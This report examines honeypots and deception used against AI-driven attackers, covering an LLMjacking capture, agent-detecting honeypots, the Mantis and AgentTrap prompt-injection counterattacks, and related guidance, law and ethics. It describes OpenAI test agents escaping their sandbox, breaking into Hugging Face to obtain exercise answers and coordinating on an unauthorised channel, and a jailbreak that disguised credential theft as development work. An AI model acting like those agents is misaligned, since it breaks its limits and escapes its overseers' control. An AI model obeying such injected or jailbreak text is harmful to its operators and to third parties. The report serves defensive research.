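A single request to a honeypot can be more informative than all the others. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 requests, mostly reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files. One request contained the complete working instructions of an AI attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

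The attacker's software had no model of its own, so it searched the internet for exposed models and sent them instructions, so that one of them would plan the attack at its owner's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The instructions described about 74 tools, for purposes such as scanning for targets, copying databases and controlling hijacked machines. They included an order to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, and a jailbreak that presented the theft of passwords and keys as routine development work and banned words like "illegal" from the model's replies.

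Defenders could use this information to recognise the tool elsewhere, and it would have been hard to get otherwise, since an ordinary victim might not record the prompts. Ollure ran at around the same time but recorded no attacker using it to direct attacks on others, so what defenders learn from a honeypot depends a good deal on luck.

### Telling AI agents from bots and people

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, built a honeypot to find out how often AI agents attack computers on the internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how it was adapted from Cowrie, a scripted honeypot that poses as a server that accepts remote logins. AgentSnare's designers later used Cowrie for comparison.

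The honeypot has to distinguish three kinds of visitor. It hides instructions in its welcome message, its files and its replies to common commands to separate AI agents from ordinary bots. One message, addressed to "LLM", is a request to enter the meaningless command "cat8193" before continuing with the task. A scripted bot can't follow this instruction, but a language model may. If it does, the honeypot sends a question about the model's purpose, in one case as a request for a poem on the subject.

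A curious person might also enter the command, so the honeypot then checks the visitor's speed. In the researchers' tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed longer to read and type. Speed alone would not identify an AI agent, because most ordinary bots are just as fast.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, eight of them from possible AI agents. One of the eight was probably a person, because it often took more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 attempted attacks, with 14 possible agents and three that also passed the speed test. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

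These numbers are a poor estimate of how common AI attackers are now. They are a year old, and the test misses any agent that ignores hidden instructions. It would also classify a slow agent as human, which matters more now that many models reason at length before they act. The honeypot covers only one type of service at a handful of addresses. The group behind the Claude Code attacks, for example, had chosen its targets and had no reason to visit a random server.

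Some researchers also try to identify which model is behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes BlackSea, a honeypot that does this with tampered files. The files run code on the attacker's machine, so BlackSea is a counterattack as well as a decoy.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' safety measures to see what they could do. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises and broke in to get them.

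SC Media's *Dead drops in public* summarises OpenAI's account and the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The test environment let the agents reach the outside world only through a program that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get onto the internet. They then took over someone else's poorly secured server and used it as their base.

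The agents got into Hugging Face through the software that reads the settings of uploaded datasets. Two flaws in it let them read files and then run their own code on a production system. From there they gained administrator rights over several of the company's internal clusters, the groups of machines that run its services. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, roughly 160 an hour over a campaign of about 108 hours.

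The agents also stored tools and stolen files in two public repositories on Hugging Face itself. Security researchers monitoring the site found 544 items there and retrieved 510. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, add that the agents coordinated the attack through a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

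Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion. SC Media's summary of the company's account mentions no decoys, so the case is not evidence for or against them. It does show which parts of an AI platform an attacker may pass through. The agents entered through a program that handles customers' data, rather than by stealing a customer's password or tricking a model into misbehaving. The imaginary company would also have such a program.

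### Trials in 121 British organisations

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tested decoys inside working organisations. Woollacott's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots* reports that the NCSC set out to learn whether decoys help discover intrusions that have already happened, whether they keep discovering new ones, and whether attackers change their behaviour when they know decoys are in use across the country.

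The trials involved 121 organisations, 14 companies that sell deception products and 10 product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment. In its first findings, published in December 2025, the NCSC concluded that deception can work and that decoys can reveal activity on many kinds of system, including old or unusual ones, as ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports. But without a clear strategy, an organisation risks getting more noise rather than insight.

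Most of the organisations thought deception could be valuable, but that judgement was based largely on users' opinions of the products. The trials lacked measures of outcomes, such as how many days an intruder goes unnoticed with and without decoys. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports how many intrusions the decoys found, so the first two questions remain open.

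The NCSC also found that sellers use inconsistent terms, so buyers struggle to tell what a product does. Beginners lacked impartial advice and real examples to learn from. A badly configured decoy may miss an intruder while its owner assumes all is well, or may even give the intruder a way in. Someone also has to keep adjusting the decoys as the network changes.

Only 10% of the organisations would say publicly that they use deception. The NCSC thinks the others may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers are less confident when they believe decoys are present. The Tularosa study offers some support for this, though only for paid testers.

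Answering the third question will take a much larger deployment. The NCSC plans at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud services, along with two million honeytokens. To tell whether the publicity had any effect, it would still need to compare attacks before and after attackers learned of the decoys, or compare Britain with a similar country.

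### What a convincing decoy costs

More realistic honeypots usually carry more risk and need more upkeep. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review research on honeypots and language models. A simple imitation is cheap and safe but easy to recognise, especially if its owner keeps the default settings. One study they cite used 20 telltale replies to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. A real machine is more convincing, but someone has to maintain it and prevent intruders from using it to attack others.

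Since late 2022, researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by using a language model to imitate the machine. The model can generate a plausible reply to almost any command, and there is no real system for the intruder to take over. But it can't make anything happen outside the conversation. If an intruder enters a command to download a program from their own server, the model can generate a message saying the download succeeded, but the server will have no record of the request.

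Bridges and colleagues also question whether most visitors are worth the expense. In a three-week test on the internet, the best language model lengthened the average attack session from 2.96 to 5.83 commands, but 99.2% of activity came from simple scanning scripts. They suggest fixed replies for scripts and real machines for skilled people, and argue that language-model honeypots are best suited to AI attackers.

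In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested honeypots of this kind against AI attackers. Five language models imitated 16 web applications, and four AI agents each tried to reach a set goal, such as changing an administrator's password. The agents could stop if they thought they had found a honeypot. They sent an average of 78.5 requests to the language-model honeypots and 30.7 to simple ones with fixed rules. They recognised the language-model honeypots 24% of the time on average, and the simple ones far more often.

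The attackers' model fees averaged 3.5 times the honeypot's, even though the honeypot reprocessed the whole conversation before each reply. This cost advantage disappeared in some pairings where the attacker used a cheap model. The experiment had no real application alongside the honeypot, so it measured how long the decoy kept attackers occupied, not whether it prevented harm.

Slow replies often gave the honeypot away. The fastest of the five models typically took 3.3 seconds to reply and the slowest 13.7, far longer than many web applications take. The researchers tried to speed up the honeypot by using a faster model, DiffusionGemma, and by reusing stored replies. The table shows the results against one agent, Gemini CLI, for these versions and for Trapster, an existing honeypot product that can use a language model.

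| Honeypot | Typical reply time | Recognised as a honeypot | Passed tests of normal behaviour | Average requests from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 seconds | 38% | 97% | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, stored replies | 2.5 seconds | 59% | 81% | 77.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.6 seconds | 50% | 89% | 82.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, stored replies | 0.2 seconds | 79% | 81% | 78.8 |
| Trapster with a language model | 0.5 seconds | 99% | 11% | 44.1 |

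Gemini CLI also mistook many real applications for honeypots, so the recognition rates are more useful for comparing designs than as estimates. Attackers recognised the fastest version of DiffusionGemma more often than the slower one, probably because a stored reply can contradict something they have already seen, so consistency may matter more than speed. In another test, the researchers told the honeypot to convince attackers that the application was secure. Attackers then stayed longer, sending 101.9 requests on average, but recognised the honeypot 45% of the time.

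An AI service may be easier to imitate than an ordinary web application, because customers expect a language model to take a few seconds. Elzer and colleagues timed a real Ollama server, which took 2.1 to 2.9 seconds to process even a short prompt. A small model behind a fake AI service could therefore answer at a believable speed, and it would correctly answer the simple sums that visitors use as a check.

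Letting the model answer every visitor would be wasteful. Answering Ollure's 290,887 visits with replies as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average in *Honeyval* would have taken about 62 million output tokens, mostly to tell scanners which models were available. Bridges and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which a filter gives scanners fixed replies and passes only unusual requests to the model. The filter also prevents an attacker from running up the owner's bill by flooding the decoy with requests.

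Besides model fees, decoys need computing power, bandwidth and network addresses, which limit how many a defender can run at once. Mirra, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Honeynet Configuration*, propose an AI agent that decides which decoys to switch on as an attack develops, but have tested it only in simulation. The total cost can be substantial for a large organisation. Woollacott reports that National Grid, which runs much of Britain's electricity network, was looking to award a £1 million contract for honeypot technology.

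The attacker doesn't always pay their share, either. The operators of the tool that Symantec caught planned to run it on other people's models. If such a tool spent hours in a honeypot, the defender would pay for the honeypot's replies and a third party would pay for the attacker's reasoning. The operators would lose time, but the 3.5-fold cost advantage would not discourage them.

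## Official guidance, law and ethics

General security guidance supports the use of decoys much more than guidance written for AI does. The law mostly allows a company to deceive intruders on its own machines, but is far stricter about defences that affect someone else's.

### Where official guidance places deception

NIST's general catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has two entries on deception. SC-26 covers decoys that detect, deflect and help to analyse attacks, and SC-30 covers concealment and misdirection, which can include realistic but false information about how well protected a system is. Both are optional, and neither is in any of NIST's baselines, the sets of measures it recommends as a starting point for systems of low, moderate and high importance.

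Deception is more prominent in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), NIST's guidance for systems that must keep working after an advanced attacker has got in. Deception is one of 14 techniques designers can choose from, and NIST divides it into obfuscation, disinformation, misdirection and tainting. Tainting means hiding something like a beacon in data that a thief may take. Obfuscation includes encryption, which Yuill and colleagues would call denial.

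NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), has no category for deceptive defences. The main defences it describes against adversarial examples are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, all forms of hardening. The omission is reasonable for adversarial examples, because adaptive attacks thoroughly defeated trapdoors.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, publishes two relevant frameworks. Engage is entirely about deceiving and studying intruders on a network. Ghifiardi says it treats denial and deception as planned engagement with defined goals, which fits the advice of Yuill and colleagues to start from the action the defender wants the attacker to take. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems and the measures against them. As of 2025, those measures included query limits, model hardening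 and the detection of adversarial inputs, but not decoys. The closest measure was making a model's outputs less precise, for example by rounding its probabilities, which conceals information without misrepresenting it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is more specific about protecting a model. It draws on interviews with 32 experts to describe five levels of security against the theft of weights. Honeypots first appear at level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. The report's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the files. Level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, calls for "high-quality and heavily monitored honeypots".

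The report adds that using honeypots is controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective", but it doesn't give their reasons. One difficulty may be that level 3 also requires central, restricted storage for the weights, so a well-informed insider might be suspicious of a copy on a neglected server. An outsider who has just broken in would have less reason to be suspicious.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's levels to research methods, which are harder to protect because they also exist in conversations and people's memories. Level 4 includes "canary traps", in which a company gives different people or teams slightly different versions of a document, such as a training recipe. If one version turns up elsewhere, the company can use its details to trace the leak. Ten details with two versions each would be enough to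 distinguish 1,024 recipients. However, two recipients who compared their copies could find some of the differences and remove them.

| Guidance | Status of deception | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control catalogue | Optional, and outside every baseline | Attacks on computer systems in general |
| NIST cyber-resiliency guidance | Optional, one of 14 techniques | Advanced attackers who have already got in |
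| NIST machine-learning taxonomy | No category of its own | Attacks on models and their data |
| MITRE Engage | Recommended, as the subject of the framework | Intruders on a network |
| MITRE ATLAS | No decoys as of 2025 | Attacks on AI systems |
| RAND | Listed from level 3, with a note of expert disagreement | Theft of weights |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Canary traps listed from level 4 | Leaks of research methods |

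Neither RAND report sets a binding standard. The later one is explicitly descriptive. It sets out what a given level of protection would probably require and leaves companies to decide whether they need it. Its measures don't include honeypots, but a company following it would also choose a level of protection for its model weights, and that level may call for honeypots.

### Mantis, a decoy that counterattacks

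None of this guidance recommends attacking the attacker. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested Mantis, a system that can do so. Mantis uses a decoy to deliver a prompt injection, which is text that a language model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. Attackers normally use this technique against AI assistants, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

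The decoy is an easy target, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw. Mantis waits until the visitor breaks in, then adds a message to the decoy's reply telling the agent that it has nearly succeeded and needs to take one more step. Formatting codes hide the message from a person viewing the reply in a terminal or browser. Waiting for the break-in gives the defender evidence of bad intent. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress, and that encouragement worked better than the usual order to ignore previous instructions.

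Mantis has two modes. In the passive mode, the message sends the agent to search for valuable files in an endless fake file system. Each listing can contain thousands of folder names, which the attacker's model has to process at its operator's expense. None of the agents in the tests turned back once inside. In the active mode, the message gets the agent to download and run a program that opens a connection giving the defender control of the attacker's machine. A direct order to open this connection was unreliable because models often recognised it as malicious, so Mantis hides the dangerous part in the download.

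The researchers tested three AI attack tools, running on GPT-4o and in most cases also on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines rated "very easy". The tools succeeded in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and 11 of 450 runs with it. Mantis trapped the tool or took over the attacker's machine about 95% of the time.

Pasquini and colleagues chose machines that were easy to break into because a fast attacker gives the defence little time to work. But the decoys were often even quicker to break into than the real weakness, so the agents usually reached the decoy first. The main comparison was also with no defence, so it can't show whether the hidden instructions protected the machines better than the same decoys would have if they had simply blocked anyone who broke into them.

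### How newer models respond

These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fixed injections had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, although attacks that adapt to the model can still succeed. The paper's strongest attacks use a team of AI agents that share notes as they search for wording that works. A defender could run a similar search in advance, but would have to guess which model the attacker will use.

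Wang, Zhao and colleagues included a lure based partly on Mantis among the 13 fixed traps that failed to protect their web applications. None of their four attacking models acted on it. This wasn't a fair test of Mantis, because the researchers placed the text in an ordinary web page instead of waiting until the agent had broken into a decoy. The agents seem to have ignored the lure because it was unrelated to what they were trying at the time, a problem that Mantis's timing is meant to solve.

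AgentTrap, the honeypot by Wang, Yu and Sun, asks an agent for the access key to its AI model. It is closer to Mantis because it acts only after the agent's behaviour shows that it is pursuing the decoy. It obtained nine keys, all from the tools CAI and PentestAgent running on DeepSeek models, with six keys in six runs on the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three in six on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It obtained none in 18 runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused.

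The result depended on the tool as well as the model. Three other tools running on the same DeepSeek models leaked no keys in 18 runs. One of these, Strix, carried out its attacks in an isolated environment without access to the key, so it couldn't leak the key even if the model was fooled. Pasquini and colleagues had warned that attackers could limit the active mode in this way. A counterattack is therefore most likely to work against a cheap model in a carelessly built tool, and least likely against a well-resourced attacker.

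Pasquini's later paper *Say Shibboleth* describes honeypots that identify the attacker's model without injecting instructions. A fake service might require a written explanation of a software change before it releases credentials, and the wording helps to reveal which model wrote it. In tests with 15 candidate models, the system identified the right one about 90% of the time. Agents could give a false name when told to, but their writing still helped to identify them. Because the defender runs nothing on the attacker's machine, this method avoids most of the legal problems with Mantis.

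### Decoys at home and effects elsewhere

Under the main computer-crime laws in the United States and the United Kingdom, whether an act is a crime depends largely on whether it was authorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or to damage one deliberately by sending it harmful code. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access and unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer. Neither act stops a company from putting false files on its own servers, but neither exempts victims who hack back.

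Mantis's passive mode mostly stays within this limit. Its endless folders, like the endless file, stay on the defender's server, and the agent can leave at any time. The risk is greater if the defender aims to run up the attacker's bill or exhaust their machine, because a court could see that as intent to harm someone else's system.

The active mode is much harder to defend legally. Under the British act, access needs the consent of someone entitled to give it. The company could argue that it never broke in, since the attacker's own agent ran the program and opened the connection, but a tricked agent can hardly consent on behalf of the computer's owner, who may not be the attacker. AgentTrap raises a similar problem, because a company that used a captured key to look through the attacker's account would be accessing another firm's service without permission.

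Recent changes have done little to make counterattacks safer. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly allows companies to run defensive measures on their own systems, but not measures that substantially harm other people's systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it temporarily that November, so companies relying on it need to check that it is still in force. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2025 would let the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers, but a company still couldn't counterattack without a licence.

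The UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report weaknesses in systems. This would not obviously protect a company that took over an attacker's computer.

False answers raise a different legal problem because they can reach customers. American law prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about things that matter to their decisions. British rules on unfair commercial practices, which took effect in their current form in April 2025, let the regulator fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A company could reduce the risk by stating in its terms that it may alter answers when it suspects copying or misuse, but a general warning would not necessarily excuse giving a harmful answer to an innocent customer.

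### Entrapment, privacy and liability

Under American criminal law, a company that runs a honeypot on its own doesn't normally entrap intruders, although people sometimes object that it does. Entrapment requires a government agent to induce someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. A server that sits on a network also gives intruders an opportunity to break in without pressing them to take it. English courts can halt a prosecution if the state has lured a person into crime, but under the leading case, *R v Looseley* (2001), the police may offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit one.

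The risk grows if the police direct the company's work or the bait becomes more persuasive. An advertisement inviting people to break into a server would be harder to justify than an unlisted machine. HoneyTrap, the defence that leads a jailbreaker on over several messages, carries the same risk. If its decoys encouraged someone who had asked a borderline question to go further, the record would be poor evidence of what that person originally intended.

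Recording what visitors do also raises privacy questions. American wiretapping law generally prohibits intercepting communications but lets a party to a conversation record it. The owner of a honeypot can usually claim to be a party to commands sent to it. This argument is weaker if an intruder uses the machine to exchange messages with someone else. Some states also require the consent of everyone in the conversation.

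In the UK, a network address can count as personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to keep it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists network security as an example of a legitimate interest that may justify this. The company must still collect no more data than it needs and delete the data once it no longer needs them. These duties matter most for shadow copies and decoy replies, which are much harder to justify than a honeypot with no customers because they may record the private conversations of customers whom the detector wrongly flagged.

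A company may also be liable if an intruder uses its honeypot to attack somebody else. The victim could claim that the company negligently left a machine open to criminals and failed to control it. The claim would be stronger if the company had watched the attack and let it continue in order to learn more. Companies usually guard against this by blocking or strictly limiting the honeypot's outgoing connections, which is sensible even though it makes the honeypot less convincing to an intruder who tries to download tools.

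Blocking a fake AI service's outgoing connections may not be enough to stop criminals from using it in attacks. The attack tool that Symantec caught needed only a model's answers, which it could act on from elsewhere. A honeypot that ran a capable model and answered such a tool truthfully would help a criminal plan attacks. Ollure avoids this problem because it gives simple replies with no model behind them. A company that wants more realism could use a small model and filter its answers.

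### Is it right to deceive an intruder?

The simplest ethical objection is that deceiving anyone is wrong, even an intruder. The usual reply is that an intruder, like a burglar, has no claim to accurate information about where the valuables are. The intruder chose to enter and can avoid being deceived by staying out. Deception may also be gentler than the alternatives, since a fake file harms nobody who leaves it alone.

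This reply works less well for staff. An engineer who opens the imaginary company's "weights-archive" folder may be a thief, or may be curious or looking for a misplaced file. Planting bait among colleagues can also damage trust. The company can reduce these problems by treating an alert as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of guilt, and by avoiding bait that a conscientious employee might feel obliged to investigate.

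### False answers that reach honest people

False answers can reach honest users, who have done nothing to give up their claim to the truth. One defence is that a stolen model or a successful jailbreak could do far more harm than a few wrong replies. That depends on how many replies are wrong and what people do with them, and the argument is weak when a refusal would prevent the same harm. False answers become harder to justify as the potential harm from a mistake grows, and are hardest to justify in medicine or engineering, where someone may act on them.

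Researchers who test AI models are especially likely to receive false answers, because their work looks like an attack. Suppose a university team tries 200 jailbreaks and the model returns 40 convincing decoys. If the team believes the decoys, it will report that 20% of its attempts worked when perhaps none did. If it checks them and finds that they are false, it may instead underestimate how much dangerous information the model can produce. Either mistake could mislead regulators and the public. The company could give approved researchers accounts without decoys, or tell them afterwards which replies were false. But approval gives the company some control over who can test its product, and independent researchers may not want to ask for it.

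Canary traps can also mislead a company's own researchers, who could waste weeks of computing by following an altered training recipe. The company can largely avoid this by varying only details that don't affect the result, such as the wording or the order of independent steps, but a thief could more easily remove these variations by rewriting the document.

### Machines that belong to someone else

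Attackers often work from computers they have taken over. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a stranger's poorly secured server as their base, so a counterattack would have hit that server and its owner. The owner might be a small business, or a hospital that needs the machine to keep running. Even Mantis's passive mode can cost an innocent person money if the attacker pays for the model with a stolen account.

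Supporters of counterattack can reply that the machine is already doing harm and that its owner would want someone to stop it. A brief intervention might also protect the attacker's next victims. But the defender usually can't ask the owner or find out what else the machine does, and a mistaken command could cause more damage than the original attack. The defender can often get much of the benefit by blocking the machine and warning its owner, its hosting company or the police. Warnings work more slowly than a counterattack, which matters against an AI attacker, but the block takes effect immediately.

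### Secrecy and public notice

A decoy needs some secrecy, yet staff and customers have a fair interest in knowing how a company watches and misleads people. Under RAND's recommendations for level 3, the company tells employees that it monitors how they use the weights, partly to deter theft, but most of them don't know which honeypots exist. It could similarly tell customers that it sometimes gives suspected attackers false answers, but not what triggers those answers.

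Disclosing that some answers are false could make the deception less effective, because an attacker who expects false answers will check them more carefully. Warnings did little to weaken the defence in the Tularosa study, but they concerned fake machines, which honest customers never rely on. Customers who learn that some answers are false may start to doubt all of them.

Someone outside the security team also needs to know which files and answers are false. Otherwise, nobody else can check whether the team is deceiving the right people or whether an old decoy is being used in real work. The company could give a confidential list of the decoys to a lawyer or an outside auditor, who could then review false alarms and hear complaints from people the company had wrongly deceived.
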